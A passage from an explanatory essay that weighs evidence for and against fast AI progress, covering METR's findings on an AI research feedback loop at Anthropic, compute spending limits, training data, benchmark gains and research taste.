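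If METR is right about the role of AI, its findings establish that there is a feedback loop at Anthropic, but not that the loop is self-sustaining. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The acceleration still needed human researchers, and it may have needed steady growth in compute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI's assistance, though there are signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

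Staff estimates also suggest that the loop is weaker than individual researchers' productivity gains imply. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, and people overestimate such gains. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said that an eightfold rise in code per developer almost certainly overstated the increase in productivity. Even a real twelvefold gain for individuals might not speed up the company much, because experiments still have to wait for computing power and someone has to decide which ones are worth running.

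In September 2026, before METR's report, Ramez Naam asked where the "intelligence explosion" was. He read OpenAI's success rates on real research tasks as flat, whereas a strong feedback loop should raise them. OpenAI's November figures weaken this objection, as they show success on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubling between March and October. But two dates aren't enough to tell whether the improvement is speeding up.

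*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research. In the paper's model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. One simulation assumes that AI fully automates software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and it produces unlimited growth within six years. The result shows that modest automation outside software could make a large difference, but not that software research is about to be fully automated.

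### Spending, chips, power and data

Rising investment is another reason to expect fast progress. Companies have bought more computing power every year, which allows larger training runs and more experiments. But spending can't keep multiplying. A company that spent $100 billion this year and doubled its budget annually would need $1.6 trillion four years from now. Long before then, it would have to find enough electricity, chips and investors willing to wait for a return. If computing power grew more slowly, trends that depend on it would slow too.

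Supporters of a fast transition can reply that better methods may make up for slower hardware growth. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. This is the most direct evidence available, but it covers only one company and one year. METR also has little confidence in the conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

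Developers seem better able to avoid a shortage of good training data than the other limits. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that models could generate their own training data by acting in simulations and in the real world. It would be harder to generate useful practice in negotiating contracts, since no program can check whether a contract is good. According to the paper, it is equally possible that current methods will reach their natural limits by the end of the decade.

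### Abilities without a trend line

Models are mastering new benchmarks quickly, which also supports the fast view. On ARC-AGI-3, the best official score on the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. Sceptics reply that developers make the fastest progress on what they can measure, so the benchmarks that models have mastered are a biased sample of what people can do. No one has a long series of scores for choosing a good research question, keeping a client's trust, or learning a job over a year.

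Some forecasters' own experience supports the sceptics. Before Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended AI research, they asked twelve co-authors why the agents would most likely fall short, if they did. Seven named creativity and judgement, and one named execution. The agents did the engineering, but their papers failed largely for lack of creativity and judgement, as most of the co-authors had expected.

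Lifland and colleagues try to account for one of these abilities, research taste, by extrapolating it in their forecast. This is better than ignoring it, but taste is much harder to measure than success on a coding task, and a straight line through uncertain estimates can look more precise than it is. The fast view also doesn't depend on AI having good taste yet, because AI can speed up experiments while people choose the questions. Anthropic seems to work this way now. A company that dismissed its researchers would no longer have people to choose the questions, so the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 depends on taste improving about as quickly as coding has.
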